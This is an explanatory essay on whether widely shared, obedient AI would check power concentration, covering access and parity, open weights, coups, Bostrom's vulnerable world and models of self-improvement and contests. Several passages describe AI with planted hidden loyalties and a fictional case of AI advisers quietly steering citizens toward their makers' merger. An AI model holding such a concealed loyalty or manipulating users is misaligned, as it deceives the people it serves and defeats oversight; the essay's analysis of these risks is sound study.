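# Would widely shared, obedient AI prevent the concentration of power?

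## The claim that many obedient AI systems would check one another

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, concentration of power means that one person, company or government controls so much capable AI that nobody else can stop them. People who study the risks of AI usually discuss this alongside the danger that AI systems escape human control altogether. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, named the same two dangers when a podcaster asked him about the biggest risks of superintelligent AI, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. If engineers solved the problem of control, their machines would reliably obey whoever held them, including a would-be dictator.

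A common reply to the worry that obedient AI could concentrate power is that many firms, many states and perhaps every citizen will have AI that works for them, so anyone who seeks dominance will face others with the same tools. The strength of this reply depends on what it means to "have" AI, and on some assumptions that its proponents often leave unstated.

### Why obedience raises the fear of tyranny

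An AI system is *obedient* (researchers also say *intent-aligned*) if it tries to do what its holder wants, whatever the holder's aims. The *holder* is the person, firm or state whose instructions the system follows, and a *controller* is a holder with enough AI power that others might be unable to stop it. OpenAI's wording comes close to this definition of obedience. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want powerful systems to be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control", but do not specify which humans. The models on sale in 2026 are only partly obedient, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. The worry is about future systems that would not refuse, or copies that a developer keeps for itself and can instruct as it likes.

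Rulers have always depended on other people. *Liberty by Design* points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians even under a direct order, and that employees who receive an illegal instruction may balk at it or tell the public. An institution that runs entirely on AI has no such people. The size of a human workforce also constrains its leader. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone leading that many people has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least tolerable, which a leader with an AI workforce would not have to do.

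Hadshar describes a coup by an automated army as one way to seize a whole government, and gives three ways it could happen (a report on AI-enabled coups from the research organisation Forethought covers similar ground). Officials might have the machines trained to be loyal to a head of state instead of the law. Someone might plant a *hidden loyalty*, a concealed disposition to serve a person other than the apparent holder. Or an attacker might hack many systems at once. She grants that all this may sound far-fetched and that mature democracies almost never suffer coups today, though that record comes from a world in which coups needed people to carry them out.

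Governments also depend on taxpayers. A government has selfish reasons to keep its citizens healthy and content, since they work, pay taxes and might rebel. Hadshar argues that these reasons would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue, even where elections continued.

### Open-weight models and hosted access

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, that the developer produces through training. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download these *open-weight* models, modify them and run them on their own machines. Under *hosted access*, the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can change the terms, alter the model or end the service.

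Nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied, but a provider of hosted AI can close an account at once, or make its answers worse without telling the customer. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes how Anthropic was criticized in 2026 for a policy that could do the latter to users who appeared to be training competing systems with its product. Anthropic reversed course. Even so, customers with hosted access can use the AI only within limits the provider sets, and they may not know what those limits are.

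Hardware limits who can run an open-weight model. News Anyway reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Anyone can download the model, but running it takes *compute* (the computing power used to train AI models and to run copies of them), and running a million copies takes an enormous amount.

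### The argument in premises

Written out step by step, the reply to the fear of tyranny goes like this:

1. Obedient AI gives its holder the labour that rulers once had to get from willing people.
2. Many firms, states and citizens will hold obedient AI.
3. Almost none of them want to live under somebody else's unchecked rule.
4. Their systems do what they want, so their systems will work against such rule.
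5. Together, their systems will outweigh those of any one controller.
6. Therefore no controller will gain unchecked power, and the world is safer if obedient AI spreads widely.

Both sides accept the opening premise, since the fear of concentrated power arose from it. The claim about what people want is also fairly safe. Hadshar, who takes the danger very seriously, is partly optimistic because almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration. The remaining steps rest on more assumptions, and they follow only if five conditions hold.

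| Condition | What has to be true | Where the argument relies on it | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Many holders have capable AI and nobody can easily cut them off from it. | Many will hold obedient AI (2) | A provider closes its critics' accounts on the eve of its own bid for power. |
| Parity | What they hold is close enough to the leader's AI, in quality and in quantity, to matter. | Their systems outweigh the controller's (5) | The leader runs a hundred million copies of a model far better than anything its rivals have. |
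| Independence | Their systems serve them and nobody else, and do not all fail together. | Their systems do what they want (4) | Millions of citizens consult AI advisers that quietly favour the company that made them. |
| Joint action | Holders can combine against an aspiring dominant actor in time. | The systems count "together" (5) | Every state waits for another to move first, until none of them can. |
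| Net restraint | AI in many hands restrains would-be tyrants more than it adds new dangers. | Wide spread makes the world safer (6) | A model that helps citizens resist a dictator also helps a small group make a new pathogen. |

Parity in AI means matching a rival in both quality, which is what one copy of a model can do, and quantity, which is how many copies the holder can run. A country that downloads the world's best model but owns a hundredth of the leader's chips has matched the leader only in quality.

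Independence is the least obvious of the five because, strictly speaking, obedience guarantees it. A model with a hidden loyalty is not obedient to the person who believes they hold it, but that person may have no way of telling. Hadshar's profile illustrates this with an invented story. By 2032, a fictional American company, Apex AI, wants to merge with its rival Paradox AI, and the merged firm would control 60% of the compute behind US AI systems. Nobody has lost access to AI, and citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger. The advisers are mostly older Apex or Paradox models, and they argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Independence can also fail without anyone intending it, if many holders rely on the same few models or on models with a common origin (a *model monoculture*) and one flaw disables them all.

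### A few developers, many states or every citizen

People who make this argument do not all have the same holders of AI systems in mind, and the conditions affect the argument differently depending on who is supposed to do the checking.

In the narrowest version, a handful of competing developers check one another. Only these developers need access to AI, and each has full access because it owns its models. But they have to be closely matched. If three developers have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the world's AI capacity, the smaller two can match the largest only by opposing it together. If the largest buys one of them, it has 70 per cent and the remaining developer can't match it. The public takes part only as customers and voters, and relies on the developers remaining real rivals.

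If states are to check one another, each government needs capable AI on machines that no foreigner can switch off. With enough chips, it might be able to use an open-weight model, but it couldn't rely on a foreign company's hosted service. A state might not need to match its rivals if it can ensure that attacking it would do the attacker more harm than good. Checks between states would not prevent domestic tyranny, because evenly matched governments could restrain one another perfectly while each oppressed its own citizens.

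The citizens' version does address a government that turns on its own people, but it has the most demanding requirements. Billions of people need access. No citizen can match the controller alone, so only their combined capacity can count. If a controller runs ten million copies of a model and each citizen runs one equally good copy, ten million citizens have to act together just to match it. Joint action therefore matters more in this version than in the others. Net restraint is also hardest to achieve here, because "everyone" includes the people one would least want to have a powerful and obedient machine.

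### Naam, Buterin and Altman on spreading AI

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam describes a choice between a "Singleton" and a "Plural" future. In the Singleton future, a single AI dominates, and safety depends on its design and on the most trustworthy people happening to build it first. In the Plural future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from that wide access. Naam expects accidents and malicious use, as with every technology since the printing press. He argues that the burden of proof falls on those who think AI is an exception, because a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments.

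Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is less sure that power will spread by itself. In "Balance of power" (December 2025), he argues that automation and proprietary technology weaken the forces that used to keep large actors in check. He favours deliberate measures to spread control of technology as well as its use, so he treats the five conditions more as goals than as predictions.

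Altman has held versions of this view for over a decade. Around the founding of OpenAI in 2015, he compared AI to human society, where most people are decent but there is an occasional Dr. Evil. Elektor quoted him as expecting that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this far likelier than one AI becoming a billion times more powerful than all the rest, so he was assuming that AIs would be roughly equal in power. In September 2025, he said he used to worry a lot about the concentration of power but now foresaw a "huge up leveling" of people, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*.

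The worry returned in 2026, when Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way". His June plan with Pachocki promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). This version of the claim spreads AI among citizens. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that the April text offered access for end users but did not mention competing providers, so OpenAI could stay at the centre and still call the result decentralised. On a later podcast covered by NDTV, Altman did endorse competing providers, saying "I believe in pluralism" and adding that it would not be good for OpenAI alone to have the technology. Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »*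 reports his theory that there are several laboratories because, with stakes this high, many founders trust only themselves to build the technology.

Altman accepts that AI will contribute to hacking and fraud, but holds that the benefits and the added agency for ordinary people outweigh this, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Justify Accepting Some Risks*. However, *Our principles* allows for periods in which OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

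Altman has also described how access and parity could fail together. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), citing The Information, reports that he set out three possible endings of the AI race at a staff meeting in October 2026. In one, which he called "terrible", a single developer first builds AI that improves itself, pulls ahead of the industry and cuts its rivals off from the chips they need. In the ending he reportedly preferred, an international body modeled on the UN's nuclear watchdog would audit the strongest systems before release and control the world's use of compute, rather than leaving the holders of AI to balance one another freely.

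These remarks seem at odds with OpenAI's practice. Its strongest models are closed, and the two open-weight models it released in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are less capable, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) notes. OpenAI did sign an industry letter in July 2026 against restrictions on open weights. Whether OpenAI's practice contradicts the remarks depends on what counts as holding power. Hosted access brings AI to hundreds of millions of people who could never run a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) on their own hardware. But they hold very little power if holding it means they would still have the AI after a dispute with OpenAI.

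### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Arguments from strategy and philosophy can show whether the conclusion follows from the conditions, and they sometimes reveal a condition that nobody had noticed, but they cannot settle how likely any of the conditions is. A mathematical model can show how large a lead must be before followers stop mattering, but only for a growth rate that the modeller assumes. Measurement can supply some of the missing data, such as how many months followers need to reach the leader's level and who owns the chips. These data are relevant to access and parity, and they go out of date fast.

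Past struggles over weapons, new media and leading states are the best record of joint action and of whether wide distribution did more good than harm. The comparison is limited because none of those technologies could replace soldiers and clerks. Researchers can study independence experimentally by planting a hidden loyalty in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. They can also test whether AI helps groups of volunteers cooperate, though results from a few hundred volunteers may not hold for a population facing a coup. The events of 2026 show how companies and governments behaved when they had real reasons to restrict powerful models or pressure their makers, but there are only a handful of such cases, and none involved AI that could replace an army.

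## Arguments about whether widely held AI would be stable

Critics of wide distribution think that even if many people had capable, obedient AI of roughly equal strength, the resulting balance would break down, probably violently. They therefore doubt that wide distribution would restrain the powerful overall. Defenders think that powerful people stay answerable only while others are roughly as strong as they are. Much of the disagreement is about how hard future weapons will be to make and to stop.

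### Why a balance might not last

People who want AI in every citizen's hands sometimes compare it to firearms. Citizens with rifles can't defeat an army, but they might make oppression harder. The comparison is weak because a rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while advanced AI could design new weapons for its holder, or design better AI that designs still better weapons. At the extreme this becomes *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI does the research that produces a better one. Two holders who are equal in January might be very unequal by June, and neither may know what the other's system has invented.

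That uncertainty could make even peaceful holders dangerous. If ten governments had equally good AI, and each knew that any of the others might be weeks away from a weapon it had no defence against, a government with no wish to rule anyone might still attack first out of fear. This would be a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would do better if all held back, but each would be tempted to strike, and a government that lost would have no later round in which to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because each side could still hit back after the other struck. AI might remove that ability by giving one side a way to destroy the other's arsenal first.

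Some holders would attack out of ambition. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that if several people have AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental work, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. Obedience makes this easier, because a planned takeover requires AI that follows instructions. They don't think catastrophe is inevitable, and they think good governance in particular could reduce the danger.

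If the public also holds such AI, the number of holders becomes a problem. Suppose that a billion people have it and one in ten million of them wants to kill as many people as possible, which makes a hundred attackers. If defenders stop 99% of them, one still gets through. That would be an excellent result against ransomware but a disastrous one against engineered pandemics. Attackers can also choose whichever domain has the weakest defences, so on this argument wide distribution is safe only if defence wins in every domain, including drones, cyberattacks and weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

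The remaining option is to stop people from making the weapons at all. As laboratory equipment and computers get cheaper and smaller, this would require watching more and more places, including hidden ones. Whoever ran such complete surveillance could also use it to find and crush political opponents. Trying to make wide distribution safe would then bring back unchecked power. Some critics conclude that the world would be safer if only a few people, or even one, controlled the strongest AI.

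That conclusion also assumes that the few would rule tolerably. The argument for this is that past tyrants were often cruel because they feared losing power, or because they wanted land and labour. A ruler with secure power and superintelligent help would have nothing to fear and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. He might even become a better person over the decades. But nobody has ever been in that position, so this is mostly guesswork about psychology, and he could order his AI to flatter him. Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home while his private regime in the Congo killed people on an enormous scale. Greed for rubber explains a lot of the killing, but so does the fact that the Congolese could not hold him to account.

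This argument applies only to AI that can invent such weapons or improve itself very far. Some people who make it accept that spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer, but they want the spread to stop before models can threaten everyone. It's hard to know in advance when that will be, and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Gaps in the case against distribution

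Knowing how to design a weapon is not enough to build one. The basic principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, but making a bomb still requires large industrial plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. If most terrible weapons are like this, capable AI in private hands adds less danger than it seems to. Software and pathogens are the worrying exceptions, because malicious code needs no factory and a pathogen makes its own copies. AI self-improvement also takes a great deal of compute. A citizen running one copy of a model is unlikely to out-invent a company running a million, which makes the citizen less dangerous but also less useful as a check on the company.

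The claim that whoever strikes first wins is also in tension with the assumption that many people would hold AI. If a first strike could disable every rival, the earliest developer could use it before anyone else caught up, and AI would then never become widely held. Striking first would be much less attractive if rivals could survive and retaliate. Critics can answer that the earliest developer might be able to win but hold back because winning would take a war, and that someone less troubled by bloodshed might attack later. That could happen, but only with a fairly narrow range of weapons, those decisive enough to tempt a ruthless holder but destructive enough to deter the earliest developer.

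Defenders of wide distribution also note that when an attacker's technology improves, so does everyone else's. If someone uses AI to design a virus in a basement, thousands of other people can use AI to design a vaccine, so the capability needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising. This argument is more convincing for designing a vaccine than for delivering it, because the defenders have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them, while the attacker only has to release the virus once.

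### How the offence-defence balance changes with scale

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more, which is roughly what cheap AI labour would let them do. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when both are spending little and the defender when both are spending a lot. For example, an army with too few troops to cover its border leaves gaps that invaders can get through, but it can close those gaps once it has enough troops to cover the whole border.

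A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
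|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

As both sides search more, the program first becomes less safe and then much safer. Even in the last row, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough. The result also depends on both sides searching about equally well. If the attacker finds 99% of flaws and the defender only 50%, about 50 flaws stay open. This effect would therefore give citizens with mediocre AI little protection against a controller with excellent AI.

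The software model assumes that flaws are limited in number and quickly repaired. But hospitals and power stations often run old software for years, and nobody can quickly repair weaknesses in the human immune system. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore gives some reason to hope that abundant AI will eventually favour defenders in cyberspace, but much less reason to expect the same for pathogens. The critics of distribution need to show only that attackers keep the advantage in one domain.

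### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that worry precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Physicists could not have known in advance that nuclear weapons would need materials that are hard to get. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one using an electric current and everyday materials such as glass and metal. Banning the materials would have been hopeless, and a few people in every large population would have used the bomb.

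His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would act destructively even if they suffered greatly for it. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

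Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would weaken the case for spreading AI among citizens. Bostrom also described a "safe first strike", a technology that lets a powerful state destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. This would weaken the case for spreading AI among states, even if no private citizen had the technology. He did not claim to know that either technology is possible. His remedies included far more effective preventive policing and global governance, and he acknowledged that both could make tyranny worse.

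Some proposals try to avoid total surveillance by tracking materials instead of people. Governments already track fissile material, and could also track large data centres and orders for synthetic DNA. Rival governments could share control of a monitoring system, and cryptography might let it report a forbidden experiment without revealing anything else. These ideas work best when a dangerous project needs something scarce, and do little against a weapon made from ordinary supplies.

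Vitalik Buterin favours wide distribution but has also proposed a central way to slow AI down. The crypto news site Coinlive reported that he wants legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a global "soft pause" mechanism in industrial-scale hardware. This mechanism would cover data centres, not billions of private devices, so it would need far less surveillance than Bostrom's scenario. But somebody would have to operate it, and a government that could slow everyone else's chips while exempting its own would have an enormous advantage.

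### The case for keeping actors roughly equal

One argument for spreading power is that people listen to those they need. A company that ignores complaints can lose staff, customers or the government's goodwill. If one AI project became stronger than everybody else combined, its leaders would no longer feel that pressure, however decent they were when they started. The project would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

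A second objection applies even if the leaders stay decent. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, people who live well only because a benevolent controller allows it have lost an important kind of freedom. Predictions that a secure ruler would be generous don't answer this objection.

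Rough equality among a handful of AI projects would preserve some of this pressure if they didn't collude. However, the argument is about why equality is worth having, and a critic can accept all of it and still expect equality to end in a war or a plague.

Buterin's answer is to change which technologies arrive first. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes d/acc, his programme of decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. It would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He thinks the terms belong together because, as the crypto news outlet Unchained summarised his reasoning, decentralisation discourages people from attacking one another, which in turn helps democracy. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes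 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* covers a later proposal aimed at parity, in which outsiders would build products that work with a dominant company's system without its permission.

Defensive acceleration makes distribution safer in any domain where it succeeds. It also avoids much of the surveillance dilemma, since clean air in a building protects the occupants without anyone watching them. But it doesn't guarantee a defence against every weapon, and some defensive research also helps attackers, since an AI that finds software flaws for people who will fix them can find the same flaws for thieves.

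### Coups in a world with several strong developers

Even if developers were equal, a coup could still happen inside one country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

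Forethought agrees with the optimists that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had these abilities. But it sees a serious risk even if several companies are similarly capable. One reason is that a president might command all of an army's robots regardless of who built them. He might not need all of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Another reason is that three competing robot manufacturers might all use the same AI company's models to design their products, in which case one secret loyalty or software flaw could compromise all three.

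Exclusive access can also arise within each company. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. That lead may not matter much now, but it could become a huge gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research. As AI replaces human researchers, fewer employees will need access, and executives may be able to conceal how capable their systems have become. Executives at rival companies could then be evenly matched with one another and far ahead of everyone else. If one of them attempted a coup, the others might stop it if they noticed in time, but that would be hard if the capabilities were secret.

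Forethought's scenarios are illustrations, and it says they require AI far beyond what existed in 2025. Most of the military scenarios also require armies to give autonomous machines control of a great deal of force. The scenarios still show that independence and joint action can fail even while companies remain at parity.

### Sharing capabilities or sharing control

In view of these dangers, Forethought recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties, but it would share some more widely than others.

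| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking and cyber defence | At first, only people securing critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can plant a loyalty that others can't detect |
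| Strategic planning | The public in most cases; otherwise a broad group that includes auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Forethought argues that moving from one holder to several removes much of the danger of a coup, while adding far less danger from terrorists than a public release would. It most wants to avoid having a single holder. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards, but suspects that many would-be usurpers would never try without an easy opening. That seems plausible for executives who gain too much power without planning to, but less so for a head of state who has already begun removing other checks.

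Another proposal is to have only a few of the strongest systems and spread political control over them. For example, a legislature could vote on a system's priorities, or the system could consult AI representatives of individual voters. Citizens would gain influence without gaining the ability to make a pathogen. But the system would have to obey the voting procedure even when the people running the data centre told it not to. If those people bypassed the procedure, citizens would have no comparable AI of their own to respond with.

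Having at least two independent projects would make secret loyalties easier to detect. Forethought notes that a lone project might be the only organisation skilled enough to check its own models for them, and that the AI doing the checking might share those loyalties. If several projects were similarly capable, one company's systems could monitor another's. However, the projects may race, leaving less time for safety, and thieves would have more places to steal a model from.

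### What each side needs to be true of weapons

Unrestricted distribution is safe only if every weapon that could devastate civilisation is either out of reach for small groups, even with superb AI, or can be stopped by defenders almost every time. Weapons that need scarce ingredients or factories too big to hide would be harder for small groups to build. The case for restriction needs only one exception, a weapon that is cheap, devastating and very hard to counter. It also requires restrictions on AI to keep that weapon out of people's hands, which they would fail to do if someone stole a model or discovered the weapon without AI. Finally, the few remaining holders of AI must be less dangerous than the weapon.

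If only states can build the worst weapons, a balance among a few governments could work while citizens use AI with narrower limits. Deterrence would then require that each government's forces can survive a surprise attack, because otherwise a rival could strike first without fear of retaliation. It would also require that victims can tell who attacked them. If someone released a pandemic anonymously, the victims wouldn't know whom to punish.

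The answer may also change over time. Suppose that filters and rapid vaccine production could make engineered pandemics survivable, but would take ten years to put in place everywhere. Releasing a model that can design a pandemic pathogen would be reckless in the first year but might be acceptable in the eleventh. Somebody would have to keep the model restricted during those ten years, which is also when the danger of a coup would be greatest.

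## Mathematical models of one leader against many followers

Both sides of the argument about stability care how equal the holders of AI would be. People often state the gap between holders in months, which is hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is improving. Simple models can convert months into relative strength, and relative strength into a chance of winning. These models show only what follows from their assumptions. The worked examples below use invented numbers unless a source is named.

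### From a lag in months to a ratio

Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months and that a follower lags by *L* months, meaning it needs *L* months to reach the leader's current level. The leader's capability is then 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's. With a four-month lag, this ratio depends heavily on *T*.

| Months per doubling (*T*) | Leader's capability relative to a follower four months behind |
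|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 1 | 16 times |

A follower who stays exactly four months behind can therefore fall much further behind in relative strength if progress speeds up. The result also depends on what is doubling. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful for defending a power grid, so inferring power from capability requires a further assumption.

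The table uses the same *T* for everybody, but recursive self-improvement might shorten it for the leader alone. Suppose both sides double every four months and the follower is four months behind, so the ratio is 2. The leader's AI then takes over most of its research, and for six months the leader doubles every month while the follower continues as before. The leader doubles six times and the follower one and a half times, which raises the ratio to 2^5.5, or about 45. If the follower then starts doubling every month too, it needs five and a half months to reach the level the leader had reached by then. An observer who tracked only the lag would see it grow from four months to five and a half, and would miss most of the increase in the ratio.

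Diminishing returns could undo this. If the leader runs out of easy improvements after those six months and goes back to doubling every four months, a follower who repeats the leader's burst of progress brings the ratio back down to 2 half a year later. The large lead would then matter only if it gave the leader a *first-mover advantage*, a gain that followers cannot undo by catching up. For example, the leader might disable the follower's data centres.

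Leaks also limit the ratio, even if the leader never slows down, so secrecy matters a great deal to a leader who wants to pull away. If the leader gains *g* doublings on the follower each month, and the follower closes a fraction *c* of the gap each month by copying or stealing, the gap settles at *g*/*c* doublings. In the example, *g* is 0.75. If the follower closes 10% of the gap each month, the leader ends up about 180 times as capable. If it closes 25%, the ratio is 8, and at 50% it is less than 3.

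### Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

This result depends mostly on the assumption that AI could cut the leader's doubling time so sharply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Automating AI research is not enough to produce it, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

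Their condition uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Better AI adds to research effort, research effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the elasticities around this loop multiply to more than 1, and dies out if they multiply to less than 1.

The nine economists estimated two of the three numbers from existing data. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. (Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model of a given ability takes less compute.) They set the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The third number, the response of research effort to better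 AI, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must add more than about 15% to research effort.

The best available estimate is lower, at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. On this evidence the loop was not sustaining itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

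However, that 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new model on research seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. The calculation also leaves out revenue from better AI, which could buy more chips and speed up progress even with a weaker research loop.

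Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it starts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls only by half, and it won't fall much further until the other process improves. Better algorithms may also need more compute before they help much. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. This hurts a leader who is short of chips, but it also hurts followers, because a leaked algorithm may be worth little to someone who can't afford to use it at scale.

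These equations describe a single stream of AI progress rather than a race between developers. The economists warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power, but they argue this informally and don't derive it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes several developers in its model. For a single developer, Burtsev defines a reproduction number *R* = *χa*/*σ*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a virus. Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. When *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Spending more money speeds up progress in his basic model but doesn't by itself push *R* above 1.

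With several developers, improvements can also spread from one to another. Suppose each of three developers has an *R* of 0.6 alone and gains another 0.3 from each of the other two. None would be self-amplifying alone, but the network has a reproduction number of 1.2. In Burtsev's simulation of secretive laboratories, by contrast, the developer with the strongest internal loop gradually pulls ahead of the others.

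Sharing might therefore help developers stay close to parity while speeding up all of them. Burtsev's open network takes about 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive laboratories, even though the open network puts in less research effort. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanisms, so these figures are not forecasts. But if openness does shorten this interval, it would leave less time to build defences against what the new systems can do.

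### From a ratio to a chance of winning

Suppose we know how much each holder has. Economists often model the resulting struggle with a *contest function*, which gives contestant *i* a chance of winning equal to

*x*ᵢ^*m* / (*x*₁^*m* + *x*₂^*m* + … + *x*ₙ^*m*)

where *x*ᵢ is what contestant *i* puts in, *n* is the number of contestants, and *m* controls how far the contest favours the larger side. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the result can also represent a share of the prize instead of a chance of taking all of it. de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, call a contest "poor-rewarding" when *m* is below 1 and "rich-rewarding" otherwise.

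Suppose a leader has 40 units of AI capacity and ten followers have 6 each. When *m* is 2, the leader's 40 units count as 40², or 1,600, and each follower's 6 units count as 36, for a total of 360. The leader's chance is 1,600 out of 1,960, or 82%. If all ten followers pool their units, the combined 60 count as 3,600 and the leader's chance drops to 31%.

| *m* | Ten separate followers | Six pool, four stay separate | All ten pool |
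|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 82% | 53% | 31% |
| 3 | 97% | 57% | 23% |

*Leader's chance of winning*

The followers hold 60% of the resources in every cell of this table, so we can't learn much from their total alone. When *m* is 1, the leader wins 40% of the time whatever the followers do. When *m* is higher, the leader's chance of winning depends almost entirely on whether the followers combine. When *m* is lower, combining helps the leader, because the contest favours many small contestants over one big one.

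Nobody knows what *m* would be in a struggle between holders of advanced AI, and it might differ between, say, cyberattacks and elections. Hirshleifer thinks that in battle, a side gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. If the same were true of AI, joint action would be very valuable, but a small lead would also be very tempting.

An alliance's chance of winning also depends on when it forms. Suppose again that the leader doubles every month and the followers every four months. Only relative amounts count in the contest function, so we can keep the followers at 6 units each and let the leader's 40 grow. It passes the followers' combined 60 in less than four weeks. With *m* at 2, an alliance of all ten followers has a 69% chance of winning at the start and a 44% chance a month later. An alliance that took a year to negotiate would have almost no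 chance in this example.

Hirshleifer also pointed out that, under this function, if two rivals both put in nothing, either can win everything by putting in a tiny amount, so neither has a reason to stay disarmed. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. This suits conflicts in which the loser keeps something because it has places to hide or the winner gets tired.

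Peace is possible in this alternative, but one side may also surrender. In one of his examples, one side values the prize four times as highly as the other and spends about 66 units. Its rival spends nothing and accepts a 7% chance of winning. An ambitious controller might likewise meet no resistance from people who could have fought but cared less about the outcome.

### Why followers might not combine

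An equation that adds ten followers together leaves out the difficulty of getting them to form an alliance. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that with three contestants, two will ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, roughly the case where *m* is above 1. When they do, the weaker two tend to join against the strongest, as defenders of a balance of power would hope.

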